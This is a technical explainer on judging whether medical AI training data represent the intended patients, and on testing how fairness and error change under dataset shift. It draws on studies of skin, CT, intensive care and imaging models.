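For most diagnostic models, the best benchmark is therefore a recent list of the hospital's own patients who meet the written description. It reflects the equipment actually in use and every combination of age, sex and illness among those patients. But it leaves out people who never reach the hospital, so it is worth comparing with local disease rates. If those rates suggest that B should make up 40% of the patients but B makes up 30% of the list, the hospital has found an access problem that changing the training data will not solve.

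### What "representative" can mean

Whether a dataset is representative of the benchmark depends on what "representative" means. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller showed in 1979 and 1980 that writers used the word in several incompatible ways, and writers still do. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) examined 108 papers that introduced datasets at a leading AI conference in 2021 and found that ten called their data representative without any justification. Four meanings of the word matter for clinical data.

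In survey statistics, a sample is representative if every member of the population had a known, non-zero chance of selection, even if the sample's makeup differs from the population's. For example, a hospital that reviews the charts of a random 10% of its patients in group A and 50% of those in group B can estimate the overall disease rate without bias by counting each reviewed patient in A ten times and each in B twice. Estimating how common a disease is, or how often a model errs across a region, requires a sample that is representative in this sense. Routine clinical records seldom qualify, because nobody knows a patient's chance of appearing in them.

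A miniature has the same proportions as the population, such as 700 patients from A and 300 from B. Developers need one to choose an alarm threshold or check calibration, since both depend on how common the disease is among the intended patients. Coverage instead requires enough patients from every relevant group, whatever the proportions. It suits training a model to recognise how a disease looks in each group, or testing the model's performance in each. A dataset's suitability also depends on the task, so the same set of skin photographs may be adequate for recognising acne but useless for recognising melanoma.

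Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared miniature and coverage samples, each of 31,306 people, as training data for models that predicted income. They used census records of 195,665 working Californians. The miniature sample kept the proportions of 54 combinations of age, sex and race, while the coverage sample favoured people with unusual features. In California, models trained on the miniature sample had a lower mean squared error, 0.792 against 0.832. But models trained on the coverage sample came closer to equalized odds between White and Native American people, with a disparity of 0.0010 against 0.0017, and predicted better in 41 of the 50 places outside California (49 states and Puerto Rico).

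These effects were measured on income data, so their sizes may not carry over to medicine, but the trade-off is easy to understand. Including more records from rare patients leaves room for fewer from common ones, and patients who are rare in one place may be common in another. A third sample, chosen for variety by another method, was the most racially diverse, but diversity alone did little for fairness, since the sample's disparity was 0.0015, hardly better than the miniature's.

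### Measuring the difference

*Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of 60 measures of medical data quality, 18 of which describe or compare distributions. A developer can begin with four simple ones. In the table, p is a group's share of the dataset and q is its share of the intended patients.

| Measure | Formula | Group B in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of shares | p ÷ q | 10% ÷ 30% = 0.33 |
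| Standardised difference | (p − q) ÷ √[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) ÷ 2] | −0.52 |
| Total variation distance | Half the sum, over all groups, of the absolute difference between p and q | 0.20 (for A and B together) |
| Minimum count | Number of records from the group ≥ a chosen minimum | 1,000 records |

Researchers who study clinical trials call the first measure the participation-to-prevalence ratio. They treat a value below 0.8 as under-representation and one above 1.2 as over-representation. The ratio doesn't reflect the number of records, so a group that makes up one of 10 patients gets the same value as if it made up 1,000 of 10,000. It also has to be calculated for every group. For example, men account for about 18% of osteoporosis cases, but two osteoporosis trials enrolled only women. The ratio for women was 1.22, just above the accepted range, while the ratio for men was zero.

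The standardised difference also works for quantities such as age, where it is the difference between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation. Analysts often look into values above 0.1. Unlike a significance test, the standardised difference does not flag a trivial difference just because the dataset is large. But it compares only averages. If every patient in one dataset is 60, while half the patients in another are 40 and half are 80, the standardised difference is zero.

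A distance between whole distributions detects that mismatch. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change that would turn one set of values into the other, here 20 years. For categories such as ethnicity, the total variation distance is simpler. Neither distance shows which groups are missing, and rare groups barely affect either one. If a group that makes up 1% of the intended patients is absent from the data, the total variation distance is only 0.01.

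A minimum count guards against such an absence. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) cites a rule of thumb of 20 to 50 records per minority group. Group B easily meets this minimum, even though its share of the dataset is a third of what it should be. The minimum is also too low for testing a model, because even 20 sick patients give a very uncertain estimate of the model's sensitivity.

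None of the four measures accounts for how much the missing records affect the model. Shahbazi and colleagues describe an experiment in which models learned to tell whether a point lay inside or outside the picture of a cat. When the researchers removed the training points around one ear, the models missed 54% of the cat's points there, compared with under 5% overall. When they removed points from a patch far from the outline, performance there stayed within about 4% of performance on the whole picture. A gap in the data does the most harm where the model cannot infer the answer from similar cases, so the first concern is gaps among patients whose illness looks unusual.

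Other measures in the library describe how evenly groups are represented, which is easy to confuse with how well the data match the target population. The Hill number, for example, is the number of equally common groups that would be as diverse as the data. Becker and colleagues calculated it for the sexes in a public collection of 21,837 heart recordings and got 2.00, a perfect balance. In a subset with 4,000 men and 1,000 women, it fell to 1.47. It would also be 1.47 with 1,000 men and 4,000 women, and a dataset that scored 2.00 would be a poor match for a disease in which 80% of patients are men. They therefore recommend using the target population as the reference for measures of variety.

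The same collection shows why someone should check the raw values too. Its patients' ages appeared to span 298 years because its creators had entered the age of everyone over 99 as 300 to protect privacy. Becker and colleagues offer no thresholds for a good or bad result and doubt that fixed ones could fit every use. Researchers can use the measures to rank datasets and find gaps, but someone with clinical knowledge has to judge which gaps are acceptable.

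### When the margins match and the combinations do not

The share of women and the share of older people are margins, meaning that each describes one attribute and ignores the others. Two populations can agree on every margin and still be very different:

| Group | Intended patients | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Women over 65 | 25% | 5% |
| Women aged 65 or under | 25% | 45% |
| Men over 65 | 25% | 45% |
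| Men aged 65 or under | 25% | 5% |

In both the dataset and the patient population, half the people are women and half are over 65. Checking sex and age separately gives a ratio of 1 for every group and a total variation distance of zero. Checking them together gives a ratio of 0.2 for older women and a distance of 0.4. A dataset of 10,000 records would contain 500 older women, so a minimum count would not reveal the shortfall either.

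Suppose a model is wrong about 30% of older women and 10% of everyone else. Its average error is 11% in the dataset and 15% among the intended patients. Reporting the error for women separately does not help much, because most women in the dataset are younger. The error for women is 12% in the dataset and 20% among the intended patients.

Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impossible. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, so in 10,000 records there would be fewer than ten patients for each on average. Clinicians can shorten the list by removing impossible combinations and keeping only those in which they expect the disease, its treatment or its measurement to differ. Published statistics often give only totals for each attribute separately, which is another reason to prefer the hospital's own records as a benchmark.

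### An audit of abdominal CT datasets

Many developers of imaging models have no hospital records of their own and start from public data. *State of abdominal CT datasets* (Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 public collections of abdominal CT scans. The collections list 47,049 scans, but only 23,746 are original, and the rest come from earlier collections. A developer who trains a model on one collection and tests it on another may therefore be using some of the same scans for both. About three quarters of the collections come from North America and Europe, and none from South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa.

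A mismatch between the dataset and the patients matters medically as well as ethically. In Western patients, liver cancer mostly arises in livers already scarred by cirrhosis. In sub-Saharan Africa and parts of East Asia, hepatitis B and a toxin from mould often cause it in livers without cirrhosis. These cancers affect younger people and look different on a scan, so a model trained only on the Western form may miss them.

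Three assessors then used published documentation to rate seven kinds of bias in the 22 collections with at least 100 public scans. They rated racial bias as high in 16 collections because these covered a single racial group or came from one hospital in a racially homogeneous area. They rated selection bias as high in 15 because the comparison patients were all healthy or lacked many of the conditions that doctors confuse with the target disease.

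These ratings cover the contents of the collections, not the accuracy of models trained on them. They also involve judgment. The assessors agreed well overall (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on whether the period of collection was a problem (0.20). Six of the 22 collections had too little documentation for the assessors to rate the balance of age and sex.

### Missing race and ethnicity

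Race and ethnicity entries can be missing or wrong. Reporting standards such as STANDING Together are meant to improve these entries, but a developer with an existing dataset has to work with the entries already in it.

Sometimes the missing entries cannot change the conclusion. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 records lack a group label, and the rest come from 7,650 patients in A and 850 in B. B's share of the dataset is then 8.5% if none of the 1,500 belong to B and 23.5% if all of them do. Since B makes up 30% of the intended patients, the dataset has too few patients from B in either case.

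Deleting the incomplete records is safe only if the missing values are unrelated to the patients' group or health. The Metric Hub library includes Little's test, which checks whether values are missing completely at random. Data can pass this test even when they are not, because patients may decline to state their ethnicity for reasons that no other field captures. It is safer to keep "not recorded" as a separate group and compare its age, disease rate and model errors with those of the other groups.

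American researchers often estimate missing race data from a patient's surname and address. This can work for estimating a group's share if the analyst adds up the probabilities. If 1,000 patients each have a 30% chance of belonging to group B, the expected number in B is 300. Assigning each patient to the more likely group would put none of them in B.

Imputation is riskier for comparing error rates. An estimate based on addresses mainly identifies the patients in B who live in neighbourhoods where most people belong to B. Suppose the model is wrong about 25% of those patients and 15% of B's other patients, and there are equal numbers of each. The true error rate in B is 20%, but the rate in the imputed group would be close to 25%. Patients from A wrongly assigned to B would pull that figure back towards A's error rate of 10%. Nobody can tell which of these two errors is larger without some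 patients' own answers about which group they belong to.

When race is estimated from scans or clinical measurements, the patients who look least typical of their group are the most likely to be misclassified, and they may also be the patients for whom the model works worst. An imputed race should also stay out of the medical record, where a doctor could mistake it for the patient's own answer. Asking a random sample of patients to report their race is slower but provides a way to check the estimates. If the concern is a physical trait, such as skin colour in pulse oximetry, it is better to measure that trait.

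### Attributes a model could use as shortcuts

Differences in equipment and routine can matter as much as demographic ones. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of a dataset that combined skin images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The clinics used cameras of different quality, and the cancer clinic's pictures often included a ruler to track tumour growth. A model can learn to associate rulers and a certain image quality with cancer, and then misclassify photographs taken with a phone.

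G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, checks for such shortcuts before anyone trains a model. It scores each recorded attribute on utility and detectability. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method, defines both for images. Utility is how much information the attribute gives about the label, and detectability is how feasible it is for a model to infer the attribute from the image alone. An attribute that scores high on both but has no causal connection with the disease is a likely shortcut.

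*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) applied the tool to 25,331 skin images labelled for cancer. The attributes of greatest concern were the year of collection (utility 0.052, detectability 0.86) and the image height in pixels (utility 0.050, detectability 0.89). Both can indicate which camera or clinic an image came from, though neither has anything to do with cancer. Traces remained even after the researchers resized and cropped all the images to the same dimensions. Using an artificial attribute, they estimated that a model relying on a shortcut this informative could lose about 0.2 in AUROC in the worst case.

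In 34,386 records from intensive care, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. In 5,201 passages from medical notes, the tool looked for shortcuts in three tasks that involved spotting stigmatising language. In two of the tasks, clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. That does not rule out unfairness, because all the obstetrics patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

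The scores suggest which attributes a model might exploit, but they are only hypotheses. In the skin images, skin colour had a utility of zero, so it did not help predict cancer in that collection, but a model could still work better on some skin colours than on others. The analysis also excluded images with any missing attribute, and the tool cannot assess unrecorded attributes, such as whether a ruler is in the picture. For each attribute that the tool flags, a developer can check whether the same link with the disease exists among the intended patients.

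### Why a matching dataset can still fail some patients

Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Representativity*, argue that a dataset can match its population and still produce a model that fails part of it. They propose judging representativeness by the model's results:

PR = M(S) − M(P)

M is a measure such as sensitivity, S is a subgroup and P is the whole population. Experts decide in advance how far PR may be from zero.

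Their main example is HAM10000, a widely used collection of 10,015 skin images from Austria and Australia. They estimate that about 5% of the images show darker skin, which they consider roughly proportional to how often skin cancer occurs in people with darker skin. They trained five neural networks on the collection and tested them on 165 images from Bogotá. For one network, ResNet50, positive predictive value was 90% on the 107 images of lighter skin and 48% on the 58 images of darker skin, so PR was +0.12 and −0.30, respectively.

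Most of that gap in positive predictive value comes from the mix of cases. The published error rates imply that 79 of the 107 lesions on lighter skin were malignant, but only 19 of the 58 on darker skin, and a smaller share of malignant lesions by itself lowers positive predictive value. If malignant lesions had been as common in the darker-skin group as in the lighter-skin group, its positive predictive value would have been about 84%. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on prevalence in this way, and their gaps were smaller. Sensitivity was 89% on lighter skin and 79% on darker skin, while specificity was 71% and 59%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only 19 cancers in the darker-skin group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. HAM10000 also has no field for skin tone, so nobody can check directly whether its proportions of skin tones are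 right.

The general argument holds even if this example is weak. Matching the shares of A and B does not correct wrong labels or faulty measurements. Proportional sampling also gives the model few records of a rare group to learn from. A group that made up 5% of HAM10000 would have about 500 images, spread over seven types of lesion.

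## Testing what has shifted and whether fairness carries over

The patients in a dataset can differ in many ways from those a model is meant for, and only some of these differences make the model less fair. Suppose a new hospital records more disease than the hospital that supplied the training data. Its patients may be older, or they may be sicker than patients of the same age at the original hospital. Schrouff and colleagues developed a method for telling such explanations apart, which requires a causal diagram and a small sample of records from the new site.

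### Drawing the causal graph

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. In a model that diagnoses skin disease from photographs, the patient's age and sex (A) affect both the disease (Y) and how the skin looks in the photograph (X). The disease also affects how the skin looks, so the arrows are A → Y, A → X and Y → X. In many models that predict future illness, the arrow runs from X to Y instead, because features such as high blood pressure help to cause the illness.

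The analyst then adds a variable S for the site, which is 0 for the hospital that supplied the training data and 1 for the new one. An arrow from S to a variable means that the variable's distribution differs between the sites even among patients who are alike in all its other causes. For the skin model, the data at each site follow

P(A, Y, X | S) = P(A | S) × P(Y | A, S) × P(X | A, Y, S)

and each arrow from S changes one factor. S → A means that the mix of ages or sexes differs. S → Y means that patients of the same age and sex have different recorded disease rates, either because illness differs or because doctors label it differently. S → X means that the same disease in the same kind of patient produces different data, for example because the clinic uses another camera. If S → A is the only arrow, the change is a subpopulation shift. Two or more arrows make a compound shift.

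S can also stand for a period or a policy. Butler and colleagues give the example of a lung cancer screening programme that starts inviting people who have never smoked. Doctors would find some cancers earlier, when patients have lost less weight, so the graph needs an arrow from the screening policy to weight loss. A model that treats weight loss as a sign of cancer could then miss some of these patients.

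### Testing each arrow

For each variable in the graph, the analyst asks whether it still differs between the sites once its causes match:

1. Split the records from each site into a weighting set and a testing set.
2. On the weighting sets, train a classifier to guess a patient's site from the variable's causes.
3. Use the classifier to weight the patients in the testing sets so that the causes have the same distribution at both sites.
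4. Compare the variable's weighted average at the two sites with a t-test.
5. Repeat the comparison on many random resamples of the records and combine the results into one p-value.

A small p-value means that a difference this large would be unlikely if there were no arrow from S. Variables with no causes in the graph, such as age, need no weighting.

In the running example, suppose the disease affects 10% of patients in group A and 20% in group B, both in the training data and in the region. The overall rate is 11% in the training data and 13% in the region, because the region has a larger share of patients from B. If the analyst weights the records so that each group counts for half, the rate is 15% in both places, and there is no sign of an arrow from S to Y. If the rate in B were 30% in the region, the weighted rates would be 15% in the training data and 20% in the region, which would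 suggest a real difference in disease or labelling.

Comparing averages can miss changes that cancel out. If the region's rate were 5% in group A and 25% in group B, its weighted average would still be 15%, but the gap between the groups would have doubled to 20 percentage points. Each subgroup with enough patients is therefore worth comparing separately.

Average pixel values mean little, so for images the analyst first trains a model to predict the disease, then compares the model's outputs at the two sites. The test cannot detect image changes that do not affect those outputs.

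Schrouff and colleagues checked the method for false alarms by comparing random samples of one skin dataset with each other. At a significance threshold of 5%, the tests falsely detected a difference in 2% to 8.5% of runs. The team then removed some younger acne patients, which raised the average age of the acne cases by about 10 years. The tests correctly detected changes in age and in acne, and detected no change in the images.

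### When error and fairness gaps stay the same

The missing arrows show which properties of a model should carry over. In the conditions below, V is the set of inputs the model uses, and Y ⊥ S | V means that among patients with the same values of V, knowing the site adds no information about Y.

- **Classification error** for patients with given inputs stays the same if Y ⊥ S | V. In words, patients with the same inputs have the same risk of disease at both sites.
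- **The demographic parity gap** stays the same if V ⊥ S | A. In words, each subgroup has the same spread of inputs at both sites.
- **The equalized odds gap** stays the same if V ⊥ S | Y, A. In words, the sick patients in each subgroup have the same spread of inputs at both sites, and so do the healthy ones.

These conditions work because a fixed model always gives the same output for the same inputs. If the sick patients in a subgroup have the same distribution of inputs at both hospitals, the model will flag the same share of them, so the true positive rate cannot change. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a gap between subgroups can also stay the same by coincidence.

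The average can rise even when the condition for classification error holds. It rises in the running example because more of the region's patients are in B.

For a diagnostic model with the graph above, the conditions give these results:

| What differs at the new site | Error for given inputs | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the subgroup proportions | Unchanged if the inputs include the subgroup | Unchanged | Unchanged |
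| Only the disease rates within subgroups | May change | May change | Unchanged |
| Only how the disease looks in the data | May change | May change | May change |

### A fall in disease prevalence

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 10% of healthy patients. A hospital uses it first on 1,000 patients of whom 10% have the disease, then on 1,000 of whom 5% do.

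| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 80 of 100 | 40 of 50 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 of 900 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of all patients flagged | 17% | 13.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 80 of 170, or 47% | 40 of 135, or 30% |

Sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, but an alarm is now much less likely to be right. If prevalence halves only in group B, the demographic parity gap grows from zero to 3.5 percentage points, while the equalized odds gap stays at zero. A hospital that monitored only demographic parity might conclude that the model had become unfair, even though the only change was that fewer patients in B were ill.

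In practice, prevalence seldom changes alone. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) tested a diabetes model on outside data in which prevalence was 13.3% instead of 18.5%. Sensitivity fell from 76.2% to 68.7% and specificity from 69.5% to 67.2%. A change in prevalence alone would have left both the same. The features were also distributed differently, and one dataset used laboratory results where the other used self-reports.

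### A skin model moved from the United States to Colombia

Schrouff and colleagues applied their tests to a model that sorts skin complaints into 26 common conditions and an "other" category. They trained it on 12,024 adult cases from a service that diagnoses patients remotely at 17 sites in two American states. They tested it on 1,924 more cases from that service and on 1,843 from a similar service in Colombia. They counted a result as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three predictions.

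| Age | Accuracy in the United States | Accuracy in Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% |

The largest gap between age groups grew from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. The Colombian data contained only 226 patients aged 65 or over, so the true difference between the oldest and youngest adults could be from about 5 to 20 points. The model was trained only on adults, yet its accuracy for the 544 children in the data was 85.3%, higher than for any adult group.

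The tests found an arrow from the site to every part of the graph. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44, compared with 40 in the United States. Among patients of the same age and sex, 3 of the 27 categories differed in frequency. The images differed too, even after the team matched patients on age, sex and condition. For example, among women over 65 with seborrheic keratosis, a common benign growth, the median number of photographs per case was 3 in the United States and 5 in Colombia. None of the three requirements for fairness to carry over was met.

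The different mix of diseases does not explain the whole gap. In Colombia, the model's accuracy on seborrheic keratosis rose with age, a pattern absent from the American data, although there were few cases. Fairness did not worsen for every attribute. The largest accuracy gap between skin types was 6 points in the American data and 5.5 points in the Colombian data, but few patients had the darkest skin.

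The team made the training data more varied by adding cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, but retraining the model did not solve the problem. When they counted only its first guess, the gap between age groups in Colombia was 11.4 points, compared with 11.5 for the original model.

### An intensive care model moved between units

The second model used data from the first 24 hours of intensive care to predict whether a patient would stay more than three further days. All the data came from one Boston hospital. The researchers trained the model on 17,641 patients from general medical, surgical and trauma units and tested it on 10,442 patients from specialist cardiac units.

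The pattern of errors across age groups changed between the general and cardiac units, even though the summary figures were similar. Overall accuracy was 78.6% in the general units and 79.7% in the cardiac units, and the largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both. For patients aged 45 to 64, however, accuracy was 78.8% in the general units, well below the figure for younger patients, and 83.2% in the cardiac units, close to the best of any age group.

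The team then tried to make the model fairer by adjusting its predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups. In the general units, this cut the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment raised the accuracy gap to 11.4 points and the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16, probably because it compensated for a pattern of errors that the cardiac units did not share.

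The causal graph for this model also included patients' earlier illnesses and treatments. Cardiac patients were older, and 65% were men, compared with 50% in the general units. Five of 30 types of earlier illness differed in frequency after weighting, and so did treatments. The tests found no significant difference in laboratory results and vital signs (p = 0.45) or in length of stay (p = 0.18).

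Schrouff and colleagues warn against reading much into these last two results. To match patients, they had to balance thousands of treatment variables, and a classifier using these variables and the patients' histories correctly identified the type of unit 87.2% of the time. When two groups are this easy to tell apart, few patients in one have a close match in the other. A few records then get very large weights, and the comparison becomes too noisy to detect much.

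### Why compound shift defeats methods that assume one change

Many methods for detecting or correcting a shift assume that everything else has stayed the same. For example, if sensitivity and the false positive rate have not changed, a hospital can estimate prevalence without diagnosing anyone:

prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

With the figures from the prevalence example, (13.5% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%) gives the correct prevalence of 5%. If a new scanner also raises the false positive rate from 10% to 13.7%, the model flags 40 sick patients and about 130 healthy ones out of 1,000. That is 17% of the total, the same as before anything changed, so a hospital that monitored the share of patients flagged would not notice a difference. The formula now gives a prevalence of 10%, twice the true figure, and only 24% of the flagged patients have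 the disease, down from 47%.

Another strategy is to use only inputs that satisfy the conditions for fairness to carry over. If the site affects every variable, no inputs qualify, and a model without inputs gives every patient the same prediction, as would have happened with the intensive care model. Correcting unfairness at the original site does not solve the problem either, because the correction is guaranteed to carry over mainly when only the demographic mix changes.

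An unmeasured cause alone can produce a compound shift. In the intensive care study, the data did not include the reason for admission, which influences a patient's unit, treatment, test results and length of stay. According to Butler and colleagues, a change in such a hidden cause can alter the relation between features and outcome even if the underlying biology stays the same.

### Identifying a shift without new diagnoses

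A hospital often has many new images before it has diagnoses for them. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) identify shifts in such images using the distribution of the clinical model's outputs and a separate network's summaries of the images' general appearance. The separate network was trained without disease labels.

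If the new images differ from the reference images in appearance or in the model's outputs, the method estimates the new prevalence and resamples the reference images to match it. If the difference in appearance disappears, the method reports a prevalence shift. If it persists, the images themselves have changed. In that case, if resampling has removed a difference in the outputs, prevalence has changed as well.

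The researchers tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs by varying the proportions of diseases, sexes and scanners. With 1,000 new images, the method identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts. Tests that used only the model's outputs detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women in the chest X-rays, so a hospital that monitors only its model's predictions can easily miss a change in its patient population.

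The method cannot distinguish image changes caused by new patients from those caused by a new scanner. Mixed shifts are harder to identify, partly because estimating prevalence requires assuming that the disease still looks the same. A correction meant for prevalence can badly damage calibration when the real cause is a scanner.

A shift may also be harmless. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) compared images from two outside sites with those from the site where a tumour classifier was in use. Both sets of images differed greatly from the originals, but the model's performance fell substantially at only one site. A team that already has some diagnoses from the new site should therefore check for a fall in performance as well as a change in the data.

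### Tracing a drop in performance to its cause

When performance has fallen, an analyst can divide the change into two parts:

change in average error = change due to different patients + change in error for similar patients

In the running example, a larger share of patients from B and a doubled error rate in B each raised the average error from 11% to 13%. The division separates these causes by attributing the increase from the larger share entirely to different patients, and the increase from the doubled error rate entirely to worse predictions for similar patients.

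Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, apply this division to subgroups. Their method, SHIFT, searches for any sufficiently large subgroup in which error has risen by more than a preset tolerance, then tests whether a change in one or a few variables could explain the rise. The analyst does not have to draw a detailed causal graph or name the subgroups beforehand.

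The team tested SHIFT on a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital after discharge. When they moved the model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1% overall. In one subgroup, which made up 41.8% of patients at the new hospital, it fell by 15.4%. SHIFT pointed to the number of earlier emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. Once the researchers corrected the extraction, SHIFT no longer found a significant drop caused by differences in patients' features.

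*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) instead ranks patients at a new hospital by how closely they resemble those in the development data. At one hospital, the model's error increased gradually as patients became less similar, then rose sharply in the least similar tenth. This pattern, which a hospital-wide average would have hidden, suggests that the model may still be usable for many of the patients.

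When several causes act together, the effect of one may depend on the others. A new scanner might lower a model's accuracy by 4 points under the old labelling rules and by 6 under the new ones. Shapley values, a technique from game theory, average each cause's effect over every order in which the changes could have happened, so the scanner's share here would be 5 points. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to study models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans.

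The researchers measured the overlap between the model's outlines and an expert's. When they switched to another expert's labels, the method attributed an average loss of 7.4% to labelling and 1.6% to the scans. When they switched to another medical centre, it attributed 6.5% to the scans and 2.6% to labelling. The method thus tended to find the cause the researchers had changed. But the study had only 53 patients, and the results varied so much (for example, 7.4% ± 8.9% for labelling) that the method could easily mislead in a single case.

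Similar weighting can help explain a performance gap between subgroups at one site. Pfohl and colleagues weight all patients so that their features match those of one subgroup, then compare the model's performance on the weighted patients and on that subgroup. If the two agree, the difference in features accounts for the gap. The gap may still be unacceptable, because a model that has learned poorly from too few records can also produce this result.

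Sometimes a team has no outcomes from the new site, and its own records contain outcomes only for patients whom doctors chose to test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate a model's error at the new site by weighting each tested patient to correct for both problems. If patients with certain features are twice as common at the new site, and doctors at the original hospital tested a quarter of such patients, each tested patient counts 2 × 4 = 8 times. In experiments with intensive care records, their full method, which also corrects for errors in the weights, tracked the true error better than methods that addressed only one problem. The method assumes that patients with the same features have the same risk at both sites, and that doctors' decisions to test depended only on recorded features. The team cannot confirm either assumption from the available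 data.

### Why finding no difference proves little

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference. Suppose the disease rate in group B is 10% among 1,000 training records and 15% among group B patients in the region. With 200 local patients from B, a standard test would detect the difference only about half the time. If the analyst tested 27 conditions, as in the skin study, and applied the usual correction for multiple tests, power would fall below 20%.

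Better methods can still miss many harmful changes. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, with 8,000 records from each site, SHIFT detected a harmful change in a subgroup 56% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for two standard alternatives.

Matching patients is harder when the causes are detailed measurements. If the causes are sex and age band, many patients share the same values and are simple to compare. Hardly any two patients have exactly the same blood pressure, weight and laboratory results, so the analyst has to assume that patients with similar values are comparable. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2020 proof that no test can limit false alarms for every continuous distribution and still have useful power. It also shows that errors in estimating how the measurements relate to one another can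 produce false alarms. Broad bands make the test easier but can hide differences. For example, two hospitals may have equal numbers of patients over 65, while one of them treats many more people over 85.

The result also depends on the graph. Suppose a new hospital's patients have higher blood pressure and therefore more strokes, but the risk at any given blood pressure is unchanged. If the analyst draws blood pressure as a cause of stroke, the test matches patients on blood pressure and finds no arrow from S to Y. If the analyst draws it as a consequence of stroke, the test does not match on it and detects a shift in the stroke rate. Schrouff and colleagues describe their own graphs as illustrations that need validation before medical use.

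The tests can also compare only what both sites record. Doctors confirmed some of the Australian skin diagnoses with biopsies, while clinicians supplied the American labels. A test can show that the recorded diagnoses differ between the sites, but not whether the disease or the labelling is responsible. If doctors at both sites miss the same kinds of patients, the records may match and still be wrong. Pfohl and colleagues add that the tests may be invalid when illness and subgroup both affect who enters the dataset, unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how people were selected.

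Schrouff and colleagues therefore use the tests to find possible problems and do not treat a negative result as proof that nothing has changed. They recommend collecting some data early from places where a model is likely to be used. When the sample is small, a range is more informative than a p-value. If 20 of 200 local patients in B have the disease, their rate matches the 10% in the training data, but the true difference could be about 4.6 percentage points in either direction. If the rate were lower by that much, the model's positive predictive value in B would fall from 47% to about 32%.

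## Deciding whom to collect data from, and how much

In the running example, the model is wrong for 20% of patients in group B and 10% in group A, and only 1,000 of its 10,000 training records come from B. Collecting more records from B will help only if B's errors come from a shortage of records.

### Splitting a gap into noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh random sample of patients, and takes a majority vote of the models' predictions for each patient.

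- **Noise** is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features, because patients with identical records can have different outcomes.
- **Bias** is the error that arises when the majority vote differs from the best possible prediction, usually because the chosen kind of model is too simple. This is the statistical meaning of the word and does not imply prejudice.
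- **Variance** is the error that arises when a single model differs from the majority vote because it learned from one limited sample.

A group's error is the sum of its three parts, so the gap between two groups is the sum of three differences:

gap = |(noise_B − noise_A) + (bias_B − bias_A) + (variance_B − variance_A)|

For yes-or-no predictions, variance counts as negative wherever the majority vote is itself mistaken, since a model that departs from the vote is then right. In the running example, the split might look like this, in percentage points:

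| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Bias | 1.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Total error | 10 | 20 | 10 |

More records from B would reduce the variance, removing at most 5 of B's 20 points. A more flexible model could reduce the bias. Only new features, such as an extra laboratory test, can reduce the noise.

If noise differs between groups, a model can equalise their errors only if it gets more information or predicts less accurately than it could for at least one group. Some fairness methods reduce accuracy by randomising predictions, which Chen and colleagues consider unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

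The split also takes the recorded outcomes as correct, so the developer has to deal with any label bias first.

### Reading a subgroup's learning curve

With only one training set, a developer cannot observe the three parts directly. A learning curve gives an indirect view. The developer trains the model on random subsets of increasing size and plots each group's error against its number of records. Chen and colleagues use a standard formula for such curves:

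error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of records, α is the size of the reducible error, and β is how fast that error falls as n grows. δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, which consists of noise and any bias that more data cannot remove.

Suppose the developer keeps all of A's records and trains with 250, 500 and then 1,000 records from B. If B's error is 35%, 25% and 20%, the curve has β = 1 and a floor of 15%. It predicts an error of 17.5% with 2,000 records and 16.7% with 3,000. If the three errors were instead 20.4%, 20.1% and 20%, more records of the same kind would barely reduce B's error.

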